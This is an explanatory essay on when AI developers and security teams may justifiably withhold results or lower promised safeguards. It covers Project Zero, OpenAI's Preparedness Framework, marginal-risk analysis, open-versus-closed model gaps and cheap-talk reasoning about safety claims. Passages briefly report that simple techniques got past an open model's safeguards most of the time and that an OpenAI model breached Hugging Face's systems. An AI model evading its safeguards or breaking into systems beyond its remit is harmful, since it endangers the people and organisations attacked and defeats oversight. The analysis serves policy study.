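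Until recently, outsiders could only check whether Google's Project Zero had met a deadline after it published. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero reveals, about a week after it reports a flaw, the developer, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Anyone can then see if it fails to publish on time. Google acknowledged that this might inconvenience some developers but, as SecurityWeek reported, thought the benefits of a "fair, simple, consistent and transparent policy" were greater. A laboratory could similarly register that it has withheld a result, though in biology even the subject may hint at the result.

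Project Zero still has some discretion, because the word "may" lets it refuse one developer the 14 days it gives another. It has also waited far longer than its normal limits. It told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaw Spectre on 1 June 2017 and published on 3 January 2018, 216 days later. The delay was easy to defend because the flaw affected most modern computers and many companies had to coordinate their fixes, but a developer reading only the deadlines could not have predicted it.

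The policy's greatest strength is that Project Zero publishes unless somebody decides otherwise, so a flaw cannot stay secret just because nobody revisits the decision.

A fixed deadline suits a hazard that somebody can fix. Even for ordinary software, the deadline only approximates the date when users are safe. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix but the companies that build its software into their products have not yet passed it on. No developer can make people immune to a published pathogen within 90 days, and cryptocurrencies may need years to prepare for a quantum attack.

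### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, contains a very different exception clause. It sets out when the company may do less than it promised on safety requirements, rather than on publication. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model has High biological capability if, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. "Critical" capability, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also requires safeguards during development.

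OpenAI may lower these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

1. It assesses that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
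2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But a safety requirement also has to withstand pressure from competition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among those who responded. In Holton's terms, a rival's release is both new evidence and a temptation. The clause requires a risk assessment, which is meant to separate the two.

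The third condition restrains OpenAI less than it seems to. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has acknowledged a change, and they can check its comparison with the rival if it shares enough information. They cannot easily tell if it has lowered its safeguards without saying so. Employees are more likely to find out, because they may request a summary of the test results and the internal advice on safeguards, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

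OpenAI has discretion over most of the rest. It set no numbers for "comparable" or "meaningfully" and did not require an outside reviewer. The clause has no end date, so OpenAI does not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. OpenAI may also redact its published findings to protect intellectual property or safety, which could remove the details that outsiders need. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the public announcement, repeated most of the conditions but left out the promise to share information about the comparison.

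OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in its ordinary assessment, without OpenAI publicly acknowledging any adjustment.

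The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and appoints the group's members. The group cannot block a release. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from those that only allow an action to those that require it. They concluded that the framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risks and allows its chief executive to deploy dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, however. The analysis also covers what OpenAI had written, which is only part of the evidence about how firmly it is bound.

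OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that even a loosely worded commitment can have some effect. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Another OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

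Even here the private gain is hard to estimate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings, which would make a delay expensive. But Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. An outsider who counted only the lost revenue would have overestimated how much the pause cost the company.

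### Changing the rule instead of using the exception

An organization that finds its exception clause too burdensome can often rewrite the whole policy instead. Suppose the burden of using the exception is set at 90, but the burden of rewriting the policy is only 50. An organization with a private gain of 30 will then rewrite the policy once the hazard exceeds 20, because the gain and the hazard together exceed 50. Setting the exception's burden at 90 therefore has no effect.

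OpenAI describes its framework as a living document. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each proposed change, and the chief executive decides, just as for a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described would make the rules stricter, but the same procedure would also let it loosen them.

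The episode also shows why organizations want this freedom. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. If OpenAI had been unable to change its rules, it would have had to keep standards it considered inadequate.

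Project Zero can also rewrite its policy, and its 2021 changes took effect on the day it announced them. It had first consulted the software developers who receive most of its reports, and they have an interest in later publication. Users who might want to hear about a flaw sooner are harder to consult.

Law can set a minimum that an organization cannot rewrite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework also includes voluntary practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can drop those practices by changing that document, but it remains bound by the Act.

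An organization that makes a voluntary openness commitment can require notice, or the consent of someone outside, before a change takes effect. It can also apply new terms only to work that begins after the change, so that it cannot rewrite the rule to withhold a result it already has. A laboratory that discovers an urgent hazard in the meantime can use the commitment's built-in exception, provided that doing so is quicker than changing the rule.

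## How to judge whether openness has become hazardous

An exception for dangerous results works only if somebody can estimate the danger. The estimate depends on who could misuse the material, what they can already do without it, how much publication would add to that, how much publication would help defenders, and how long the material would stay secret if withheld. A frightening description of how a terrorist might use a result leaves out most of these factors.

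### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of releasing the weights of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. They ask how much the release adds to the danger from closed models and older technology. An open model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for example, but it adds little if the same information is on the internet. The framework has six steps:

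1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Assess the existing risk. People faked sexual images of others with Photoshop long before they could use open AI models. A bot on the messaging app Telegram, built on older techniques, produced over 100,000 such images of women.
3. Assess the existing defences. Spam filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
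4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. They may develop new defences, sometimes with the help of the open model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They found a considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images, because users can adapt an open model to depict a specific person, amateurs can then run it on a laptop, and nobody can recall the copies. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools, there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse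 and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had added to the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

The low rating for vulnerability searches is out of date because it was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and that it could also help defenders. They published the report for Anthropic, which makes Claude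 and competes with Z.ai.

The evidence on biology is thinner. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the preceding model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set. A refusal rate measures whether a safeguard works, not how much more an attacker gains from the model than from a web search. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 that made this comparison, and neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so a laboratory could not rely on the comparison either way until somebody repeated it with current models.

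The size of the marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose an amateur hacker succeeds in 10 attacks out of 100 with a web search, 30 with a closed model whose safeguards are weak, and 35 with an open model. The open model adds 25 successes compared with the web search but only 5 compared with the closed model. A laboratory can therefore choose the baseline that supports what it wants to do, whether that is withholding the model or publishing it.

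The baseline also rises with each release. If ten developers in turn publish models that each add 5 successes, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together they have added 50. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should disregard both the existing literature and the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

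The rule goes too far for material that is already public, because withholding a second copy protects nobody. It is more persuasive for material that others have not yet published, since if a laboratory publishes because its rivals are about to, those rivals can use the same excuse.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

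### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps people who want to do harm more than people who want to prevent it. Attackers gain most if they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they can understand and use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A state with its own laboratories may not need the paper, and an attacker with no training cannot use it.

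Different parts of a publication help different attackers. An original idea helps experts who would have come close to it but not reached it themselves. Code mainly helps people with less skill. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model, so a developer that withholds only the weights mainly stops attackers who cannot pay for the computing.

Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new, they have the people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

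Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A company can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Many other hazards are harder to fix:

- Master keys. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks in every building by hand.
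- Pathogens. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.
- Nuclear weapons. A design for a centrifuge that enriches uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.
- Social habits. Criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and no software update can change that.

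Some researchers hope to solve the last problem with programs that detect AI-generated content. But in tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtering its output through its developers' own detector left articles that were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count any benefits outside security, such as scientific progress, so a net harm to security is not by itself enough reason for a laboratory to withhold research.

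AI has since weakened the case for disclosure even in software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

### Harm from competition

Openness can also do harm without anyone misusing what is published. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but thought its later effects were complex. He worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to build advanced AI closer. Suppose the leading laboratory is a year ahead and wants to spend three months on safety tests. It can run them and still be ahead. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to one month, running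 the tests would put it behind.

Bostrom exempted openness about safety measures and a developer's goals from this worry, because it seemed good for both people alive today and future generations. Fear of a race is therefore not a reason for a laboratory to keep its safety methods secret.

Responding to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI in a few hands. Secrecy can slow a race by leaving one competitor far ahead, which is the kind of concentration those people fear.

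The race argument is a weak reason for reversing a commitment unless the laboratory can make it specific. There is no attacker to identify and no baseline to measure against, and the same argument could be used against publishing almost anything useful to a rival. The laboratory should at least be able to say which safety work a smaller lead would prevent and show that it is doing that work.

### How long the secret would last

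Withholding prevents harm only until others obtain the same result. Suppose it avoids 15 units of harm a year and forgoes 10 units of benefit a year, and breaking the commitment costs 10 units of trust once. If the secret lasts T years, the net result is

(15 − 10) × T − 10.

| Secret lasts | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone | Trust lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 | 1.7 | 10 | −9.2 |
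| 2 years | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 years | 45 | 30 | 10 | +5 |

A hazard that justifies a reversal if the secret lasts three years falls far short of justifying one if it lasts two months. The organization usually has to guess how long the secret will last. If both durations are equally likely, the expected result is about −2.1, so it should publish.

Withholding information briefly can still be worthwhile if publishing it would do enough harm. If publication would do 80 units of harm a year instead of 15, withholding for two months would have a net benefit of about 1.7 units.

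Brief secrecy also does more good if defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities about five months later. If defenders in the two-month example make fixes that prevent another 12 units of harm after the secret is out, the result rises from −9.2 to +2.8. The 12 units include only harm prevented by fixes that defenders would not have made in time after open publication, because publication would have given them the model too.

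*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restrictions on Mythos. That is right if the aim was to keep such abilities away from attackers permanently, but wrong if the aim was to give defenders a few months and they used that time.

### What the gap between open and closed models shows

For AI models, the usual evidence about how long a secret lasts is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot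 released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The best open model on their cyber index was GLM-5.3.

In the worked example, neither gap would justify a reversal. The result is about −8.7 if the secret lasts 93 days and about −7.1 if it lasts seven months. To break even, the organization would have to avoid about 49 units of harm a year in the first case, or about 27 in the second.

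The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

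CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre, found the same model about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. This reverses the pattern in the Raschka and Epoch figures, so dangerous abilities do not necessarily spread more slowly than general ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Laboratories and their critics can therefore quote whichever tests support their case, with the private ones making a secret look more durable.

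Judging by these gaps, an ability that a closed developer sells today is likely to be available in a downloadable model within a year. That helps someone decide whether to withhold weights, but the gaps don't measure how long rediscovery would take.

- The clock starts late. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a model secret for four months before selling it and an open model matches it three months later, the ability stayed out of public hands for seven months.
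- A matching score doesn't mean a matching danger. Two models can have the same average although only one of them can do the dangerous task, and a developer can remove an ability deliberately, as Moonshot did when it filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.
- Catching up is not always independent. Developers can train a new model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. A result that nobody can query offers less to copy, so it may stay secret for longer.
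- Past gaps do not predict the next one. AISI warned that its result could not show whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and another closed model had made in April 2026.
- Download and use are different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for home computers match the best models within a year or less. An amateur without the money to rent computing may therefore have to wait longer than a criminal group.

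The gaps also concern only AI models, so they don't measure how soon somebody else would sequence the same toxin or, as a researcher in France did, design quantum circuits like Google's. Better evidence for a single discovery is how many groups are working on the problem, how close their latest papers come to solving it, and whether they could finish once they hear that somebody has succeeded.

### Two ways to be wrong

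An organization that reverses its openness commitment when the danger is small gives up research, scrutiny and trust without need. If it keeps publishing for too long, people could die.

It can be hard to tell which error somebody has made, even months later. In autumn 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden leap in danger. Over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence of serious harm, but then a wave of critical vulnerabilities appeared that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but was nervous about it. An organization that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it only after releasing the weights.

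How much evidence it needs depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that the material is dangerous, H the net harm that withholding would prevent if it is, and C what withholding would cost if it is not. Withholding is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + H).

If publishing something dangerous would be as bad as withholding something harmless, the organization should withhold once danger is more likely than not. If it would be nine times as bad, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify withholding, or 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

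Irreversibility lowers the standard further when a short delay would settle the question. Suppose H is 270 and the loss from a permanent reversal is 30, so the chance of danger must be at least 10% to justify the reversal. The loss from a few weeks of testing might be only 3, so a chance of about 1% would justify the delay. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, releasing the weights only after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The lower standard applies only to the delay, and if the tests find no danger, the organization has to publish.

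H includes only the harm that withholding can prevent, so even a terrible hazard may not justify a reversal that would barely delay it. If others will release the same thing within weeks, H might fall from 270 to 15. If C stays at 30 because most of it is lost trust, the organization would need to be at least 67% sure of the danger before reversing its commitment.

The formula is easy to abuse, because an organization that cannot show that harm is likely can describe a worse catastrophe instead, which lowers the probability it needs to show. If the catastrophe is large enough, a one-in-a-million chance would justify withholding almost anything. The organization therefore needs evidence of severity as well as probability. It should be able to explain who would cause the catastrophe, what they still lack, and why the withheld material would supply it.

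## Why a safety explanation is weak evidence of a safety motive

A laboratory would say that publishing a result is dangerous whether it withheld the result for safety or for profit.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender divides the possible values of its private information into ranges and reports only which range contains the true value.

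Suppose a laboratory knows how hazardous its result is on a scale from 0 to 100. Outsiders know only that every value is equally likely, and they act on their best estimate. The laboratory always wants them to act as if the hazard were 10 points higher than it is, because an alarmed public tolerates more secrecy. Outsiders cannot trust an exact figure, since the laboratory would inflate it. They can learn at most whether the hazard is below or above 30.

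This is because outsiders treat "low" as 15 and "high" as 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true hazard is exactly 30, the laboratory wants outsiders to act as if it were 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two words. Above 30 it prefers "high", which therefore covers everything from a modest hazard of 31 to a catastrophe. If the laboratory wanted to exaggerate by more than 25 points, it would say "high" even about a harmless result, and outsiders would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

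### What one explanation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a safety explanation should move somebody who hears it. Suppose outsiders start with even odds that the hazard is real. The laboratory would cite safety 95% of the time if the hazard is real, and 60% of the time if it is not, because closing pays. After the laboratory cites safety, the probability that the hazard is real is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

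Out of 200 such laboratories, 95 with a real hazard and 60 without one would make the same announcement. The chance that a laboratory making it has a real hazard is therefore 95 out of 155, or about 61%. The explanation has raised outsiders' estimate by only 11 points, from 50%.

If closing is costly, so that the laboratory would cite safety falsely only 5% of the time, the same announcement raises their belief in the hazard to 95%. Someone who started at 20% would end at about 28% if closing is profitable and 83% if it is costly.

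A laboratory's silence about safety can be more informative than a safety explanation. When closing is profitable, a laboratory with a real hazard fails to mention safety only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for one without a hazard. If a laboratory doesn't mention safety, an observer who thought a hazard was 50% likely should lower that estimate to 11%.

The 61% is only the chance that the hazard is real, and a laboratory with a real hazard may still close for private gain. Suppose that 50 of the 95 laboratories with a real hazard would have closed without any private gain. Then 50 of the 155 announcements, or 32%, come from principled updating. Some laboratories may honestly mistake a harmless result for a hazard, which would raise that share a little.

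### Facts that change the rates

Outsiders can improve on 61% by finding out how easily the laboratory could have given the same explanation without a hazard. These figures are illustrative and start from even odds:

| What outsiders know | Cites safety if the hazard is real | Cites safety if it is not | Belief in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing pays, and a claim of danger also advertises the product | 95% | 80% | 54% |
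| Closing pays | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Closing pays, but a reviewer would stop three in four false claims | 95% | 15% | 86% |
| Closing is costly | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The reviewer helps because a checked claim is no longer cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Organizations often combine the two. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies speakers who combine cheap talk with messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, the result approaches ordinary cheap talk, so a token penalty for a false safety claim gives outsiders little reassurance.

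A specific claim is riskier to fake than a vague one. A later experiment could refute a laboratory's claim that its model helps novices complete a particular step in making a pathogen, but a claim of "potential for misuse" is almost impossible to refute. The prospect of rediscovery also discourages false claims, since other researchers will eventually be able to examine the same result.

The laboratory's other decisions are also evidence of its motive. If it has withheld dangerous results that it could never have sold, and published harmless ones that helped its rivals, it probably cites safety falsely less than 60% of the time. If it finds dangers only in its most valuable work, the rate is probably higher, though in AI, dangerous work is often valuable too.

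### How audiences judge a change of mind

Few people who hear about a reversal work out probabilities. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies, with nearly 6,000 participants, of how people judge leaders who change position. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of them. Nearly 800 people recruited online read about a member of the US Congress who took a stance on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral or practical reasons. They rated the politician, learned that he or she had switched sides and why, and rated the politician again.

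Participants judged leaders who changed a moral stance significantly more hypocritical than those who changed a practical one in 11 of the 15 studies, and less effective in 5 of the 15. They also gave them less support in 3 of the 5 studies that reported it. The effect was modest, but even people who agreed with the new position tended to see the leaders as hypocritical. Participants did not generally consider these leaders courageous, but in one study they thought a leader braver, though still hypocritical, when an experience such as spending time with a death-row inmate had prompted the change.

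The studies included business leaders as well as politicians, so a laboratory that has called openness a moral duty should expect accusations of hypocrisy even if it has an excellent reason for reversing. Such accusations are therefore poor evidence that it acted for gain.

People are more forgiving in experiments on foreign policy. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested reactions to a president who threatens to use force against an invading country and then backs down. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports that 39% approved when the president cited new information, compared with 33% for a president who had stayed out from the start. The difference was not statistically significant, so going back on the threat neither clearly raised nor visibly lowered approval.

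Levy and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2014 with 2,226 people, whom they divided at random into six groups:

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened force, then backed down | 29% |
| Threatened force, then backed down after new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
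| Promised to stay out, then used force after new information | 51% |

Backing down lowered approval by 22 points compared with staying out all along, but with new information it raised approval by 14. Breaking a promise to stay out lowered approval by 12 points compared with threatening force and using it, and new information removed nearly all of that penalty. The second penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found that backing down was unpopular but found no loss of support for a president who broke a promise to stay out.

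Withholding research after promising to publish it is more like backing down, since in both cases somebody announces an action and then doesn't take it. If the public treated laboratories as these participants treated presidents, a laboratory would gain a lot by citing new evidence, whether or not it had any. But Levy and colleagues told participants, as a fact of the story, that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the decision, whereas outsiders judging a real reversal usually have only the organization's word.

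None of these experiments can show whether participants judged correctly, because the leaders were fictional and had no real motives. Fritz adds in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that participants lacked much of what people normally use to judge sincerity. They did not know what the leader stood to gain or how often the leader had changed position before, and they read a few lines of text instead of watching someone speak.

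Watching somebody speak may not help much in judging their sincerity. Fritz cites research in which people distinguished lies from truth with 54% accuracy, slightly better than chance. If they were equally accurate with liars and honest speakers, judging a chief executive sincere would raise the 61% in the earlier example only to about 65%. The researchers cautioned that laboratory tests remove clues people have in ordinary life.

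Fritz advises leaders who have genuinely changed their minds to explain why in detail, because people take detail as a sign of honesty. An opportunist can follow the same advice, so detail is useful to outsiders mainly when someone can check it.

### Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

A company's record is better evidence of a safety motive than its manner. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for danger, sharing safety information and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on 30 indicators drawn from these commitments, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple,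 the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies did best where disclosure also served their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic for a programme to detect threats from insiders. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low for that.)

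A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its word. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reason not to describe its security in detail. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce any. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how likely an AI company is to keep a promise.

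It is easier to check whether a company has published a promised document than to check its motive. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories it examined.

The promises in the published frameworks are still hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, and often too vague to determine whether it had kept its word. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous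 assessment by third parties, who could examine the companies' practices as well as their public documents.

Most of these commitments concern safety rather than openness, so they are indirect evidence about reversals. But they suggest that an AI company rarely risks much by making a public statement about safety, because outsiders would struggle to prove it false. This makes false safety claims more common than they would be under an effective audit.

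### The charge of pretext

Some critics treat safety arguments for closed models as a business strategy. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or bending rules to benefit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

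The charge that safety is a cover for commercial motives has force because a company that closes a model keeps the revenue while outsiders lose access. Its warnings also make the product sound powerful. Critics can point out that companies keep building and selling models they describe as dangerous. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since a developer can monitor users of a hosted model and cut them off, but it means selling hosted access is both the precaution and the business plan.

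Defenders of closure reply that a profitable precaution can still be necessary. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stood to gain from the warning it published about GLM-5.3. But Epoch AI, which sells no rival model, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking. Anthropic's commercial interest was a good reason to look for independent evidence, and Epoch AI's ranking supported the warning.

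Supporters of openness can have interests too. When LeCun made his accusation, his employer, Meta, was giving its models away, and rules against doing so would have hurt its business. Anyone who dismisses arguments because of a profit motive would therefore have to dismiss his as well.

Readers who suspect a pretext are justified in ignoring the company's word, but their suspicion isn't evidence that the material is safe. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a real hazard before hearing the explanation, and who gives it no weight, still thinks so afterward. Even someone who completely distrusts the company's motives could therefore want the model closed, since a much smaller chance would justify closing it if publication would do far more harm than withholding.

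Critics can answer that even odds are far too high for a hazard that nobody outside the company has any reason to believe in. The two sides most need to settle how likely the hazard was before the company spoke, and debating the company's character will not settle that.

### Mixed motives and self-deception

Organizations sometimes admit to mixed motives. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. The rule from the earlier discussion of exceptions, under which an organization reverses when the hazard plus its private gain exceeds the cost of reversing, shows how such motives combine. Suppose the cost is 60:

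- If the hazard is 70 and the gain is 30, the organization would have reversed without the gain. This is principled updating.
- If the hazard is 10 and the gain is 80, the gain was enough by itself. A safety explanation is a pretext.
- If the hazard is 40 and the gain is 30, neither was enough alone. "We closed it for safety" is true as far as it goes, but the organization would have stayed open if closing had not paid.

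The last case is probably common, because people in an organization want different things. A safety team may argue for closure for two years and fail until the sales team wants it too. Every member of the safety team can then honestly give safety as their reason, and the announcement may quote them, even though the sales team determined when the decision was made and perhaps whether it was made.

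Temptation can change people's judgement, as Holton points out, and this makes motives even harder to infer. Suppose the hazard is really 40, but managers who expect a gain of 30 persuade themselves that it is 65. They can now say sincerely that they would have closed the model for safety alone, since 65 is more than 60. An audience would have no lie to detect, and even the managers' private emails would match their public explanation. Yet the expected profit influenced the decision by raising their estimate of the hazard.

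The experiments on hypocrisy provide little evidence about self-deception. Fritz doubts that the public often accuses politicians of it, and so concentrates on leaders who knowingly pretend. For a laboratory, self-deception may be the more serious possibility, because the evidence about a new hazard is usually ambiguous enough to support several honest estimates.

The bias can also favour publication. A developer whose reputation and business depend on open releases may sincerely underestimate the danger of the next one.

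## OpenAI's move from publishing to withholding

OpenAI became less open in several steps, and its explanation changed along the way. Its dispute with Elon Musk has made many of the founders' emails public, so outsiders can compare what the company announced with what its leaders told each other.

### What OpenAI promised in public

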